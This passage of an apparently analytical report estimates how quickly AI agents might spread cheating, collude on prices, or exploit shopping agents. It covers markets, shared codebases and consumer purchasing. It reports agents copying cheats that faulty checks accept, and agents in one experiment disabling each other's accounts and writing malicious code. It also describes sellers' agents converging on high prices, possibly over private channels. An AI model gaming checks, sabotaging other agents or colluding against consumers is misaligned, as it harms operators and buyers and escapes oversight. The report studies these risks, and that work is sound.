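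Noise matters more here than the speed of the machines. If profit per trade varied by ten ticks instead of five, the market maker would need four times as many trades, and the time needed would rise from two months to more than eight. The range covers only learned strategies, not crashes that fixed programs can cause together.

### Agents sharing a codebase or record

At the growth rate Vaid measured, a factor of 1.4 per round, cheating would spread from 1% of agents to 50% in about 12 rounds. If each round is one pull request and agents make one an hour, that would take half a day. If each round is one message and agents post every eight minutes, the average pace in the first hours of OpenAI's message board, it would take about an hour and a half. The fastest case on record is Google DeepMind's swarm, where the cheating went from start to finish in 27 minutes.

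Much of this spread is copying, which doesn't require a joint strategy, but the harm to the operator is similar. Agents are rewarded for cheating whenever a faulty check accepts it, and they can read each other's work by design. Cheating also spreads well within the lifetime of a project, and in DeepMind's run the spread was over before anyone responded. For these reasons, this case has the clearest evidence of a realistic risk.

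The range depends most on whether the system accepts the first cheat. No agent cheated on Vaid's second programming problem, so in many projects the process would never start.

Agents can also reach useful arrangements at this speed. Anthropic gave three agents contradictory instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote malicious code to stop each other's work. But most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

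### Agents buying and selling for consumers

A shopping agent may deal with a particular seller only once, so the two have little chance to develop a strategy together. But sellers and marketplaces remain, and can learn from dealing with thousands of shopping agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement between them, separately learn complementary ways to exploit shopping agents' biases and so harm consumers.

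How long this takes depends on traffic. Suppose 10% of shopping agents buy when they see a seller's current product description, and 12% buy when they see a new one. By the standard sample-size formula, the seller needs about 3,800 visits per description to detect the difference. With 1,000 visits a day, the test takes about a week, and with 100 it takes about two and a half months. If most shopping agents run on one model, a trick that works on one of them will probably work on many others.

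The gain from such a trick can be immediate, and a marketplace has data on every seller's listings and sales. A new model might remove the bias, but the estimated range is shorter than the usual time between major releases. Consumers may be slow to notice because they see what their agent bought but not what it passed over. There is less evidence for this case than for the others. The range also covers only the time to find one effective trick, and the marketplace would still have to adapt, for example by giving higher rankings to listings that use it.

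Sellers' agents could converge faster if they could talk to each other. Anthropic's three rounds would take three hours at one round an hour. But the agents would need a private channel, and their agreement would leave messages an investigator could read.

Anthropic expects such interactions between agents to become common, and forecasts that they could plausibly outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well. This qualitative forecast covers how much agents will interact and gives no probability of harm.

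### How the estimates change with the set-up

Keppo and colleagues' experiments give the best figures for changes in the number and type of sellers. Their test required 100 stable rounds, which the table subtracts to show when the stable period began.

| Sellers | Stable prices from about round | Time at one round an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 95 | 4 days |
| Three copies | 108 | 4.5 days |
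| Four copies | 442 | 18 days |
| Five copies | Not by round 900 | Over 5 weeks, if ever |
| A larger and a smaller model | 358 | 15 days |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | Not by round 900 | Over 5 weeks, if ever |

**More sellers** make undercutting more tempting. By the demand formula, a firm that undercuts four rivals charging the monopoly price doubles its profit for one round, while undercutting one rival raises it by 22%. Each firm will resist only if it values next round's profit at 62% or more of this round's, up from 39% with two firms. For five sellers, the eight-month end of the retail range is a reasonable starting point.

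**Mixing models** has a less certain effect. In the table, prices take almost four times as long to stabilize when models of different sizes are paired. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed above the competitive level when firms used different pricing algorithms, but they measured how high prices were, not how soon they settled. Both results can therefore be true, and customers may pay too much even if the agents never settle.

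**Noisy results** slow down agents that have to learn a strategy from profits. A shop with a tenth of the sales needs ten times as long to compare two prices, so the three days in the earlier example become a month. Noise has less effect on agents that start with high prices. Fish and colleagues still found high prices after adding noise to their market.

Pooled retraining has the largest effect on slow learners. If 1,000 markets each supplied one round an hour, they would produce 50,000 rounds in 50 hours, while a single market would take 5.7 years. A language model that coordinates in 20 rounds gains little from pooling because it can coordinate before the next update.
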